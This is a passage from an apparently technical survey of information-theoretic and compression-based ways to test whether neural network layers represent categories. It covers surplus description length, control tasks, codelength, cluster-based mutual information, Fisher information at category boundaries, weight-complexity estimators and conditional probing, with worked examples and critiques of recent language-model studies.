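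Whitney and colleagues plot a probe's loss on new data against the number of labels in its training set. The test loss of a probe trained on $n$ labels is the height of this curve at $n$, and codelength is the area under the curve from zero to $n$. Both therefore depend on the choice of $n$, which is often just the number of labels available. The mutual-information estimate comes from the height that the curve approaches with unlimited data and a flexible enough probe.

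In their theoretical example of the reversal, each input is a string of, say, 100 random bits, and the label is 1 if a certain hidden subset of the bits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is the label with 10% of its values flipped, and the other is the raw string. The noisy label gives 90% accuracy immediately and never improves. The raw string is useless at first, but after about 100 examples a learner that solves linear equations can work out the subset and make no further mistakes. Encoding the labels takes about 0.47 bits per label with the noisy label and about 100 bits in total with the raw string, so the raw string gives the shorter code beyond roughly 210 labels.

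The effect also occurs with ELMo. With 461 labelled words, the embedding layer's code was about 12% shorter than layer 1's, but with 474,838 words, layer 1's code was 43% shorter than the embedding layer's. A small study and a large one could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which layer is best for part of speech, even with the same measure and model.

Whitney and colleagues propose to fix the loss that counts as success, $\varepsilon$, instead of the number of labels. *Surplus description length* adds up the loss above this level:

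$$\mathrm{SDL}(\varepsilon) = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\max\big(0,\;L(i)-\varepsilon\big),$$

where $L(i)$ is the expected loss on new data of a probe trained on $i$ labels. The *sample complexity* is the smallest number of labels with which the probe succeeds:

$$n(\varepsilon) = \min\{n : L(n)\le\varepsilon\}.$$

This example uses the previous section's table of two layers and 1,600 labels, and counts a probe as successful once its loss falls to 0.30 bits per label. The late layer's loss is 1.00 on the first 100 labels and 0.50 on the next 100, so its surplus is $70+20=90$ bits, and its probe succeeds after 200 labels. The early layer's surplus is 315 bits, and its probe succeeds after 800 labels. Extending the data to 16,000 labels would not change these figures, as long as the loss doesn't rise again.

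Researchers can also use these measures to tell when there isn't enough data. With 461 labelled words, no ELMo layer reached the chosen tolerance of 0.1, so Whitney and colleagues report only lower bounds. With the full set, layer 1 reached it after about 238,000 labels and layer 2 after about 475,000, while the embedding layer never did. Codelength would have ranked the layers with either amount of data.

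Surplus description length still depends on an arbitrary choice, the loss tolerance that counts as success. Layer A in the example above never reaches a tolerance of 0.10 bits, so its surplus is infinite, but with a lax enough tolerance it would probably have a smaller surplus than layer B. For ELMo, the final losses were 0.17, 0.08 and 0.09 for layers 0, 1 and 2, so the embedding layer (layer 0) would also have met a tolerance of 0.2. Whitney and colleagues suggest training a large model on the raw inputs and using its loss as the tolerance. An engineer may have a natural value, such as the highest acceptable error rate for a product, but a researcher who asks whether a layer represents nouns usually doesn't.

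The surplus is also hard to estimate. For a loss between 0 and 1 and up to 1,000 training labels, their theorem guarantees an estimate within 50 units of the true surplus only if researchers repeat the experiment on about 2,100 separate data sets, which would take about two million labels. In their experiments, they resampled a single data set four or eight times.

### Five scores for a trained probe

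Accuracy, selectivity, the information bound, usable information and codelength all require researchers to train a probe (a classifier) on frozen vectors. They differ in how researchers score its predictions. The information bound and usable information are often the same number, which researchers use to support different claims.

| Score | Inputs | Cost | High value | Low value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
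| Accuracy | Vectors, labels, a probe, the share of the most common label | One training run | This probe can predict the category, if accuracy is well above that share | This probe can't improve its guesses; the information may still be there |
| Selectivity | The same, plus random labels tied to something memorable, such as the word | Two training runs | The category is easier for this probe to learn than arbitrary labels | The probe memorises well or predicts the category badly; the category may still be there |
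| Information bound | Vectors, labels, label entropy, the best probe available | One run, or dozens to search for a better probe | The layer carries at least this many bits about the label | Nothing definite, because a better probe might find more |
| Usable information | Vectors, labels, a stated predictive family | One run with the vectors and one without, or the base rates | This family can extract the category | With enough data and reliable training, this family can extract little |
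| Codelength (online) | Vectors, labels, a probe, a training procedure, a block schedule | Several runs on growing subsets, about as much computation as one or two full runs | Long code: the probe predicts badly, learns slowly or both | Short code: the probe predicts well after few labels, if the code beats one that uses only base rates |

Researchers who compute an online code can get most of the other scores with little extra computation, because training the probe once more on the full data gives its accuracy and cross-entropy. Publishing the whole curve of loss against the number of training labels would let readers choose their own $n$ or $\varepsilon$.

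### Language models in 2025 and 2026

Control tasks remain the more common answer to the complaint about strong probes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, recommends them and says that high selectivity indicates a representation that genuinely encodes the property. This claim is too strong, because selectivity only compares how easily one probe learns two sets of labels. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) uses Hewitt and Liang's original method, which gives each word one random tag.

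Other studies shuffle the labels in ways that test much less. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to detect ambition, investigation, democracy and envy in seven open language models with up to 9 billion parameters. For ambition, the probe on the last layer of Llama-3-8B was right 92% of the time. They then randomised either the labels or the embeddings in the training data, and accuracy on the original test set fell to about 50% in every layer of every model. They take this as evidence that the probes are not learning the concepts themselves.

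However, any probe would have failed this test, no matter how powerful. Labels assigned at random to each sentence carry no information about the true labels, so a probe trained on them should score about 50% on a balanced test set. In Hewitt and Liang's version, a word keeps its random tag in the test sentences, so a probe that memorises the tags scores well and the control can detect the memorisation.

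Abdelwahab and colleagues got better evidence by restricting the size of the probe. They compressed the embeddings to a few dimensions, using directions found without the labels. With 80 parameters instead of 4,096, the probe on the last layer still reached 88%. This is close to a description-length argument, as a rough two-part code shows. Eighty weights at 32 bits take 2,560 bits. The 11,854 balanced labels for ambition, at an error rate of 12%, take about 6,300 more. The total of about 8,800 bits is less than the 11,854 needed without the probe, whereas 4,096 weights alone would take 131,000 bits at the same precision.

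The best controls keep the structure that a probe might exploit. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to predict how many tokens a model still had to write, a number rather than a category. On maths problems with Llama-3.1-8B, the average error was 34.5 tokens. It rose to 66.5 when they shuffled the targets across the training batch and to 67.6 when they shuffled them within each answer, compared with 70.2 for always guessing the median. A probe trained on targets shuffled within answers can still learn which answers are long, so its poor result suggests that the real probe also tracks progress through the answer. Merzouk and colleagues argue that a linear probe is too simple to raise Hewitt and Liang's concern, but Hewitt and Liang's own linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right.

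*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to a model's written reasoning. Its probes predict whether copying a hidden state from the reasoning into another run (patching) recovers the correct answer. Patching succeeds more often with states from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. One control therefore gives all the states at a position the same random label, as Hewitt and Liang did for words. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at the same position. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random success above a random failure. All 50 probes scored higher with the real labels than with the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so they must detect something besides position.

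Some recent studies do use codelength. *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models* (2025) reports it instead of accuracy for features of speech sounds, on the grounds that probes may score well even with random labels or untrained networks. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) applies it to gender, and *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025) uses a description-length probe. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), which studies a time-series model, combines codelength with uniformly random labels, on the premise that a selective probe will compress only the real ones. A valid code can't compress uniformly random labels on average, so this control tests the code more than it tests the layer.

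Studies define "compression" differently. The study of speech sounds divides the length of the uniform code by the online codelength, and the study of gender does the reverse, so a score of 4 in the first corresponds to 0.25 in the second. Both use the uniform code as their baseline, which overstates compression for any unbalanced category.

It isn't established that codelength has changed any conclusion about a current language model. The arguments in these studies for using it are about probes in general, and the supporting experiments are mostly Voita and Titov's on ELMo. To show that the choice of score matters, a study would have to report accuracy and codelength for the same probes, find two layers or models that the two scores rank differently, and check that the difference persists across random seeds and training-set sizes.

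## Tests based on clusters and general-purpose compressors

A probe uses the category labels to find the relevant part of a representation. Researchers can also look for structure in the activations first and use the labels afterwards. The simplest way is to cluster the vectors and measure how much information a vector's cluster gives about its category. Other methods apply general-purpose compression to the activations or the network's weights without using the category.

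### Information between clusters and categories

A common clustering algorithm, *k-means*, divides vectors into a number of groups that the researcher chooses. It places that many centres in activation space, assigns each vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. Each input then has a label $Y$ and a cluster $C$, and the researcher can compute $I(Y;C)$ from the counts of each label-cluster pair, as with a confusion matrix.

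Suppose researchers sort the vectors for twelve words into three clusters.

| | Birds | Fruit | Furniture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cluster B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Cluster C | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The entropy of the category is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. The remaining uncertainty is $h(0.25) = 0.811$ bits in clusters A and B and zero in cluster C. This averages 0.541 bits, so the clusters provide $1.585 - 0.541 = 1.044$ bits of information about the category.

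Some of this would arise by chance. If we dealt the twelve words into three groups of four at random, the groups would share 0.337 bits with the categories on average. *Adjusted mutual information* (AMI) corrects for this:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(Y;C)-\mathbb{E}[I]}{\tfrac12\big[H(Y)+H(C)\big]-\mathbb{E}[I]}.$$

$\mathbb{E}[I]$ is the average over all ways of shuffling the words that keep the sizes of the clusters and categories. The score is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for a random one. Here it is $(1.044-0.337)/(1.585-0.337) = 0.57$. If every word had a cluster to itself, $I(Y;C)$ would reach its maximum of 1.585 bits, but so would every shuffle, and the AMI would be 0. (Some software puts the larger of the two entropies in the denominator instead of their average, which changes the score whenever the entropies differ.)

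The labels aren't used to form the clusters, so a high score can't come from memorising them. A low score is much harder to interpret. Suppose one unit is at +1 for birds and −1 for everything else, while another is at +3 for outdoor photographs and −3 for indoor ones. Half the photographs show birds, half are outdoors, and the two are unrelated. A linear probe can extract the full bit about birds. But k-means with two clusters separates outdoor from indoor photographs, because that split reduces the distances within clusters the most. The AMI for "bird" is then about 0. With four clusters, each contains only birds or only non-birds, but the AMI rises only to 0.67 because the clusters also encode the setting.

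The AMI depends just as much on the distance measure. If we multiplied the bird unit's activation by 4, k-means with two clusters would find the birds and the AMI would be 1, although the mutual information between label and activations wouldn't change. A low AMI therefore means only that the category isn't among the largest differences between the vectors under the chosen distance measure.

### Human categories and language models

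*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, LeCun and colleagues, 2025) uses clusters to compare language models with people. Its human data come from three classic psychology studies: Eleanor Rosch's from 1973 (48 items in 8 categories) and 1975 (552 items in 10), and Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg's from 1978 (449 items in 18). The data also include ratings of how typical each item is of a category, such as how typical a robin or a bat is of birds.

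The later version of the paper covers more than 40 models. Most are left-to-right models, or *decoders*, such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, and others are two-directional models, or *encoders*, such as BERT. The comparison also includes the text encoders of CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, and two older systems, Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single fixed vector.

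Shani and colleagues took two kinds of vector from each language model. The *static* embedding comes from the input layer, before the model processes any context. For *contextual* embeddings, they put each word into the sentence "This is a {word}." and, at each layer, averaged the activations over the word's tokens. They then ran k-means 100 times from random starting points, using the same number of clusters as there are categories in the human data.

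The models matched the broad human categories well above chance, with an AMI of about 0.55. Contextual embeddings did better than static ones, and the best layer was usually in the middle or later part of the network. Size made little difference in English. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, matched or beat many far larger decoders, and the static vectors of Word2Vec and GloVe did about as well as the best layers of modern models. In OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model whose developers released intermediate versions, the AMI rose from near zero to about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. The best-matching layer later moved from the 29th to the 23rd.

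The exact scores should be treated with some caution. A detailed table for static embeddings gives BERT-large an AMI of only 0.16 to 0.27 across the three data sets, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 less than 0.04. The same table contains negative values for normalised mutual information without the chance correction. These values can't be negative, so at least one column is mislabelled. Choosing the best of dozens of layers also raises the contextual scores somewhat. Repeating k-means from new starting points hardly changed them, but this doesn't show how much they would vary with another sample of words.

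### Typical and untypical members

The match was much weaker within categories. Shani and colleagues measured the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between two vectors) between each item and its category's name, such as "robin" and "bird". They compared the ranking of these similarities with the human ranking of typicality. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. The table gives some results for the 552 items of Rosch's 1975 study.

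| Model | Type | Static embedding | Layer with the highest AMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | fixed vectors | 0.35 | – |
| GloVe | fixed vectors | 0.33 | – |
| CLIP text encoder | encoder | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| BERT-large | encoder | 0.28 | 0.15 |
| DeBERTa-large | encoder | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| RoBERTa-large | encoder | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| T5-large | encoder and decoder | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | decoder | 0.16 | 0.02 |
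| Gemma 2 (27B) | decoder | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Qwen2.5 (32B) | decoder | 0.11 | 0.08 |

In several models, the layer that best separated the categories was worse than the input layer at ranking their members by typicality. Shani and colleagues conclude that models learn the broad categories but miss fine distinctions within them. The measurement supports only the narrower claim that closeness to the category's name doesn't track typicality. A model could encode typicality in some other direction, and a probe trained on the typicality ratings would be a better test for that.

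Shani and colleagues also conclude that encoders organise concepts more as humans do than decoders. The table supports this for BERT and CLIP but not for RoBERTa or DeBERTa. Tokenisation may be part of the reason. RoBERTa and DeBERTa split each item into 2.30 tokens on average, compared with 1.65 for BERT, and the average of the static vectors for two word fragments may have little to do with the word. Tokenisation can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma also averages 1.65 tokens and its correlations are low. Shani and colleagues argue against a tokenisation effect because most of the models' vocabularies overlap heavily, but models with similar vocabularies can all split the same rare word. Their better evidence is a comparison of four model families, matched as closely as possible on training data, in which the encoders still did better. However, only one of the four families, T5,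 has an encoder.

### Trading compression against detail

Shani and colleagues also scored whole sets of categories with an objective from *rate-distortion theory*, which studies how much detail a code loses at a given length. For $N$ items in clusters of sizes $n_c$, the score is

$$\mathcal L = \Big[\log_2 N-\frac1N\sum_c n_c\log_2 n_c\Big]+\beta\,\frac1N\sum_c n_c\,\sigma_c^2.$$

The part in brackets is the number of bits of information that an item's cluster gives about the item's identity. The other part is the distortion, where $\sigma_c^2$ is the average squared distance between the vectors in a cluster and their mean. Putting all 552 items in one cluster gives 0 bits and the greatest distortion, while putting each item in its own cluster gives 9.1 bits and no distortion. The weight $\beta$ was 1 in the main analysis.

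The clusters from the models had lower (better) scores than the human categories at every number of clusters. Shani and colleagues interpret this to mean that models favour statistical compression, while people favour richer and more flexible concepts. But much of the gap comes from the method. For a given number of clusters, k-means searches for the grouping with the lowest distortion in the model's own activation space. The human categories are scored in the same space, but nobody optimised them for it. Even in random vectors, k-means would find clusters with less distortion than categories that people had drawn up for other reasons.

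Comparing scores between models is also risky, because doubling every activation quadruples the distortion but leaves the number of bits unchanged. The score had no clear relationship with general ability either. Across 13 models, its correlation with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was −0.20 (p = 0.51).

### How classification stretches a representation

Language models don't train on labels such as "bird" and "fruit", so their clusters may not match those categories. *Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) derives how the geometry of a network's activations should change when the network does train on such labels.

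Let $X$ be the input, $R$ the last hidden layer and $q$ the network's output probabilities. With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy loss is

$$H(Y\mid X)+\big[I(Y;X)-I(Y;R)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(Y\mid R)\,\|\,q(Y\mid R)\big)\big].$$

The uncertainty $H(Y\mid X)$ depends only on the data. The difference in brackets is the information about the category that the layers lose, and the divergence is the error of the output step that reads the last layer. Minimising the loss therefore maximises $I(Y;R)$. In a noiseless network that keeps its inputs distinct, $I(Y;R)$ is already at its maximum before training. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal assume a little random noise in the activations, which makes vectors that are very close together hard to tell apart, so $I(Y;R)$ depends on the distances between vectors.

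Imagine a series of images that gradually turns a handwritten 4 into a 9, and let $s$ be the position along it. Two quantities describe what a small step in $s$ changes. The *categorical Fisher information* measures how fast the category probabilities change:

$$F_{\mathrm{cat}}(s)=\sum_y\frac{p'(y\mid s)^2}{p(y\mid s)},$$

where $p'$ is the derivative with respect to $s$. It is small well inside a category, where a step hardly affects the label, and large near the boundary. The *neural Fisher information* measures how fast the activations change relative to their noise:

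$$F_{\mathrm{code}}(s)=-\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial^2\ln p(R\mid s)}{\partial s^2}\right].$$

By a classical result, the Cramér–Rao bound, no unbiased estimate of $s$ from the activations can have a variance below $1/F_{\mathrm{code}}(s)$. With many units and weak noise, a good estimate comes close to this limit. If the estimate is off by $\delta$, the category probabilities are wrong by about $p'(y\mid s)\,\delta$, which costs a KL divergence of about $\tfrac12F_{\mathrm{cat}}(s)\,\delta^2$. Replacing $\delta^2$ with the variance and averaging over $s$ gives their main formula, in nats:

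$$I(Y;R)\approx I(Y;S)-\frac12\int\frac{F_{\mathrm{cat}}(s)}{F_{\mathrm{code}}(s)}\,p(s)\,ds.$$

To keep the loss of information small, the network should make $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ large where $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is large. A network with limited capacity can't make $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ large everywhere, so the best representation is sensitive near the boundary and compressed within each category. Under one natural constraint, the optimum is $F_{\mathrm{code}}=F_{\mathrm{cat}}$. Under other constraints, the optimal $F_{\mathrm{code}}$ is a different increasing function of $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$.

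For example, take two equally common categories with normal distributions centred at −1 and +1, both with standard deviation 1. $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$ is 1 at the boundary and 0.07 at $s=2$. If the Fisher information of the activations matches $F_{\mathrm{cat}}$, the same small change in $s$ moves the activations about 3.8 times as far at the boundary as at $s=2$, relative to the noise. If one category is more spread out, the point of greatest sensitivity shifts slightly towards it.

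Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal tested the prediction on small networks. A network with two hidden layers of 32 units learned three overlapping categories of points in a plane. After training, its activations were most sensitive at the category boundaries, and to changes that crossed them. Another network, with two hidden layers of 256 units, learned to classify handwritten digits. The researchers made 31 images that changed gradually from a 4 to a 9 by interpolating in the internal space of a separate autoencoder they had trained to reconstruct digits. Averaged over ten training runs, the neural Fisher information peaked where the classifier's answer changed from 4 to 9. The same happened between a 1 and a 7, and in a network with four hidden layers.

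Fisher information is hard to compute in most networks. It was feasible here because the noise in each unit was independent of the noise in the others. But the cosine distance between the activations for neighbouring images followed almost the same curve, and it is easy to compute. This suggests testing for a category boundary by moving through a series of intermediate inputs in small steps and measuring where the activations change fastest. An untrained copy of the network is an essential control, because the images themselves may change faster in the middle of the series.

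The derivation assumes a wide layer, weak noise, inputs that vary along only a few relevant dimensions, and training on the full data distribution. The experiments suggest that the result holds somewhat more widely, but they cover small classifiers and not language models. A peak also doesn't show which category the boundary belongs to. Between a sparrow and a bat, for example, the activations might change fastest where feathers change to fur, even if the network has no category for birds.

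### Compression distance

Kolmogorov complexity needs no clusters, distances or noise, which makes a practical approximation attractive. The best-known one replaces the shortest program with an ordinary file compressor. Cilibrasi and Vitányi, in *Clustering by Compression* (2005), define the *normalised compression distance* between two strings as

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y)=\frac{Z(xy)-\min\{Z(x),Z(y)\}}{\max\{Z(x),Z(y)\}},$$

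where $Z$ is the compressed size and $xy$ is one string followed by the other. If $y$ repeats what is in $x$, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing $x$ alone, and the distance is close to 0. If they share nothing that the compressor can exploit, it is close to 1. Researchers can use these distances to cluster strings or to find each string's nearest neighbours.

The method works for texts and genomes, where related strings share long identical passages, but related activations rarely share them. Gzip saves space by replacing a passage with a reference to an earlier exact copy of at least three bytes. Software usually stores an activation as four bytes. If two photographs of the same heron produce activations that differ by 0.1%, the two bytes with the sign, exponent and leading digits will usually match, and the other two will usually differ. Gzip therefore finds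 almost no copies, and the distance between the two vectors is about as large as for unrelated photographs.

A file compressor fails even more clearly at approximating $K(Y\mid R)$. The estimate would be the compressed size of the activations with the labels attached, minus the compressed size of the activations alone. For ten thousand photographs and 2,048 units, the activations take up 82 megabytes, but gzip can refer back only 32 kilobytes, or four photographs. Unlimited memory wouldn't help, because the labels are not a copy of any part of the activations. They may be a simple function of one unit, but a file compressor doesn't search for functions. For balanced labels in random order, the estimate would be about 10,000 bits even if a threshold on one unit separated the birds perfectly.

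### Block decomposition and the complexity of weights

The *block decomposition method* (BDM) aims to detect patterns that a file compressor misses. It starts from a table of very small binary patterns, which researchers compiled by running huge numbers of small Turing machines and counting how often each pattern appeared as output. A pattern that many programs produce should have a short program, so its estimated complexity is minus the logarithm of its frequency. Vitányi criticised this method of estimating the complexity of short strings for ignoring a constant much larger than the estimates themselves.

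For a larger object, the method cuts it into blocks, looks up each distinct block $b$ in the table and adds the logarithm of the number of times $n_b$ that it occurs:

$$\mathrm{BDM}=\sum_{b}\big[K_{\text{table}}(b)+\log_2 n_b\big].$$

A hundred copies of one block therefore cost only 6.6 bits more than a single copy.

In *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity*, Sakabe, Abrahão and colleagues (2025) applied this to networks whose weights take only two values. They trained networks of five sizes to recognise handwritten digits, with 200 training runs for each size. During training, they cut the weight matrices into 4 by 4 blocks and computed both the BDM and the ordinary entropy of the blocks. Complexity fell as the training loss fell. In the smallest networks, the correlation with the loss was 0.72 to 0.81 for BDM and 0.45 to 0.53 for entropy. In the largest, the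 correlations were close, at 0.91 for BDM and about 0.86 for entropy.

Sakabe and colleagues see this as support for the idea that learning is a form of compression. But high correlations are easy to get here, because they smoothed the curves and any two smooth curves that both fall during training will correlate. In their own control, they trained a network on random inputs with random labels, so it could only memorise, and BDM still had a correlation of 0.72 to 0.77 with the loss. The more informative result is that BDM's advantage over entropy disappeared in this control.

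None of this measures whether a network represents a category. The formula contains neither the activations $R$ nor the labels $Y$, and Sakabe and colleagues distinguish the complexity of weights from the processing of inputs. A network that had learned to recognise 4s and one that had learned to recognise 9s could have the same score. Reordering the units of a hidden layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves every output the same but can change the score, because it puts different weights next to each other and so changes the blocks.

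### What quantisation discards

*Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (Bakhtiarifard, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to ordinary networks, whose weights aren't two-valued, using an estimator called QuBD.

1. Round each weight to one of $2^q$ evenly spaced levels, and number the levels from 0 to $2^q-1$.
2. Write each number in binary. With four bits, for instance, 13 becomes 1101.
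3. Collect the leading bits of all the weights into one binary array, the next bits into another, and so on. These arrays are called *bit-planes*.
4. Estimate the complexity of each bit-plane by block decomposition, and add up the results.

They applied it to 100 pretrained image models with up to 100 million parameters and found that the trained weights were less complex than random ones, mostly in the leading bit-planes. They also report that complexity falls as networks learn and rises when they overfit.

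The table of blocks limits the estimate for very large networks. There are 65,536 possible 4-by-4 binary blocks, and if the blocks were random, a bit-plane of about 3 million weights would be enough for 95% of them to appear. In larger bit-planes, the estimate grows mainly through the counts $n_b$ and captures little further structure.

Bakhtiarifard and colleagues also prove how much rounding can hide. If $x$ is an array of $d$ numbers with $q^\star$ bits each, and $y_q$ keeps only the leading $q$ bits, then

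$$K(x)=K(y_q)+K(\delta_q\mid y_q)+O(\log q^\star d),$$

where $\delta_q$ contains the discarded bits. The discarded part can be as large as $(q^\star-q)\,d$ bits. For a vector of 2,048 activations, going from 16 bits to 8 can remove up to 16,384 bits. That number alone doesn't show whether the discarded bits matter, since most may be noise and a category needs only a few.

Keeping only the signs of the weights is the most drastic form of rounding, and Bakhtiarifard and colleagues point out that it defines a different object from the original weights. The same applies to activations. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for birds and 1 for everything else. The activation carries the full entropy of the label, but its sign is always positive and so carries no information about the label. In a ReLU layer, taking signs preserves which units are active but discards how strongly.

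Eight bits can also be too few when the levels are evenly spaced over one range shared by all units. If one unit reaches −1,000 and +1,000 while the others stay between −3 and +3, the levels are almost 8 apart, and the other units end up on one or two levels. Giving each unit its own range avoids this problem. Before trusting a complexity estimate for rounded activations, researchers can train the same probe on the original and the rounded vectors. If the loss is higher on the rounded vectors, the rounding has removed or obscured information about the category.

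### Description length of sparse dictionaries

We can learn more about activations by compressing them when the code is built from meaningful parts. A *sparse autoencoder* learns a large dictionary of directions in activation space and writes each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. Interpretability researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a concept, and usually prefer dictionaries that use few directions per input and reconstruct the activations accurately.

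*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) argues that sparsity is the wrong target and proposes description length instead. Taken to the extreme, sparsity favours a dictionary with one element for every input. Each vector then needs only one element, but the dictionary is as large as the data and explains nothing. A description length counts the bits needed to specify which elements are active and how strongly, and it can also include the bits for the dictionary and the remaining error.

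Giving a category its own dictionary element shortens the total description when the element saves more bits than it takes to store. Suppose a dictionary has 16,384 elements, so naming one takes 14 bits, and stating its strength takes 8 more. Without an element for "bird", every bird photograph needs three elements, for beak, feathers and wings, which take 66 bits. Replacing all three with a single "bird" element takes 22 bits and saves 44. If one photograph in ten shows a bird, the average saving is 4.4 bits per photograph. The new element has 2,048 coordinates, which take 32,768 bits to store at 16 bits each, so the savings exceed the storage after about 7,400 photographs. If beaks, feathers and wings often appear separately, the dictionary still needs the old elements for many birds, and the saving shrinks or disappears.

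An element for a category is therefore evidence that its members share a pattern of activation common and consistent enough to justify its own element. If a dictionary has no such element, that is weak evidence that the network doesn't represent the category. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained dictionaries on handwritten digits, the shortest descriptions used elements for substantial line segments rather than whole memorised digits or tiny fragments. A dictionary can thus describe digits efficiently without an element for "4", and a linear probe might still identify the 4s from the line segments. Larger dictionaries also often split a category, for example by representing "bird" with separate elements for herons, sparrows and penguins.

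The description length of the activations doesn't depend on the labels, so naming an element "bird" requires a separate test. Suppose birds appear in 10% of photographs, and the element is active for 60% of those and 0.1% of the rest. When it is active, the photograph shows a bird 98.5% of the time, so someone who saw only those photographs would probably call it a bird detector. But the label carries 0.47 bits of information on average, and the element provides only 0.22 of them because it misses 40% of the bird photographs.

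## Ruling out correlated properties and testing use

If most of the birds in a collection of photographs appear against the sky, and most of the other subjects don't, a layer that encodes "sky" and nothing about birds will do well on "bird" by every measure so far. A probe can predict the label from the layer, the probe's loss shows that the layer carries at least some information about the label, and the labels can be encoded more briefly. The same problem arises with any property that accompanies the category in the researchers' data. Control tasks don't expose it, because sky helps to predict the real labels but not the random ones. Baker and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Some cells in the primary visual cortex respond to a bright patch next to a dark one. Their activity carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects and the texture of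 a surface, and correlation alone gives no reason to prefer one of the three.

### The choice of negative examples

The result of a test for "bird" depends on what the birds are compared with. If half the photographs show birds and the rest show cars, a unit that responds to all animals separates the two groups perfectly and carries 1 bit about the label. If the rest show mammals instead, the unit responds to every photograph and carries 0 bits. If the rest are split equally between cars and mammals, the unit responds to three quarters of the photographs, two thirds of which show birds, and carries $1-0.75\times h(1/3)=0.31$ bits.

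A claim based on such a test should therefore name the negatives, as in "this layer distinguishes birds from cars". The most useful negatives share a property with the category that the researcher wants to rule out. For birds, these include mammals, which are also animals, aeroplanes, which also fly and often appear against the sky, and empty branches, which are a bird's usual surroundings. Reporting the result for each kind of negative separately also helps, because easy negatives can hide a failure on hard ones. If half the test set is birds, and the negatives are nine tenths cars and one tenth bats, a probe that calls every animal a bird is still right 95% of the time.

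### Information beyond a known property

If researchers have recorded the accompanying property $B$ for every input, they can measure what the representation adds to it. *Conditional mutual information* is the reduction in uncertainty about the label for a reader who already knows $B$:

$$I(Y;R\mid B)=H(Y\mid B)-H(Y\mid B,R).$$

Subtracting $I(Y;B)$ from $I(Y;R)$ gives a different quantity. The total information in $R$ and $B$ together is the same whichever we count first, so

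$$I(Y;R\mid B)=\big[I(Y;R)-I(Y;B)\big]+I(Y;B\mid R).$$

The last term is the information about the label that $B$ carries and $R$ lacks. It is never negative, so plain subtraction can understate what $R$ adds but never overstate it. Suppose birds make up half of the photographs, and sky appears behind 90% of the birds and 10% of everything else. One unit fires exactly when a photograph shows a bird without sky or sky without a bird. By itself this unit carries 0 bits about the label, and the background carries 0.53, so subtraction gives −0.53. But the background and the unit's activation together determine the label, so the conditional information is the remaining 0.47 bits.

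Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, define the same quantity for a reader restricted to a predictive family:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(R\to Y\mid B)=H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B)-H_{\mathcal V}(Y\mid B,R).$$

To estimate it:

1. Write $B$ as a vector for every input.
2. Train a probe on $B$ joined to $R$.
3. Train a probe from the same family on $B$ joined to a vector of zeros, which takes the place of $R$.
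4. Subtract the test cross-entropy of the probe with $R$ from that of the probe without it.

Conditional usable information also depends on the probe family. In the example, the label is the exclusive-or of the background and the unit, so a linear probe can't use the unit, and the value for linear probes is 0.

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on the background and a whole layer together, and its loss implies at least 0.55 bits of information about "bird". The background alone gives 0.53 bits, so the result shows only 0.02 bits beyond it, about 4% of the 0.47 bits of uncertainty that remain once the background is known. Apart from sampling error, the 0.02 is a valid lower bound on the conditional mutual information, because four counts are enough to calculate $H(Y\mid B)$. If $B$ were a long vector, estimating $H(Y\mid B)$ would also require a probe, and a poor one would make the difference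 too large, as happened with control functions. Sampling error also matters for a difference this small. If the losses with and without the layer differ by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per photograph, 1,000 test photographs give a standard error of 0.016 bits.

Hewitt and colleagues applied the method to language models, with the input layer as $B$, so that the probe always had the word's identity. In ELMo, layer 1 scored 0.04 bits higher than layer 2 for part of speech under subtraction (0.20 against 0.16), but only 0.02 bits higher under conditioning (0.22 against 0.20). This supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that layer 1's advantage comes partly from recognising words. In RoBERTa, a variant of BERT, subtraction suggested that part-of-speech information fades in the later layers. Conditioning showed that only the information already available from the input layer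 fades, while the rest persists much deeper into the network.

The smallest gaps deserve caution because these results contain errors of around 0.01 bits. For sentiment on ELMo's layer 1, the conditional value is 0.17 bits and the subtracted value is 0.18. The true conditional value can't be lower than the subtracted one, since a linear probe that receives both vectors can set its weights on $B$ to zero.

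### Predicting correct code

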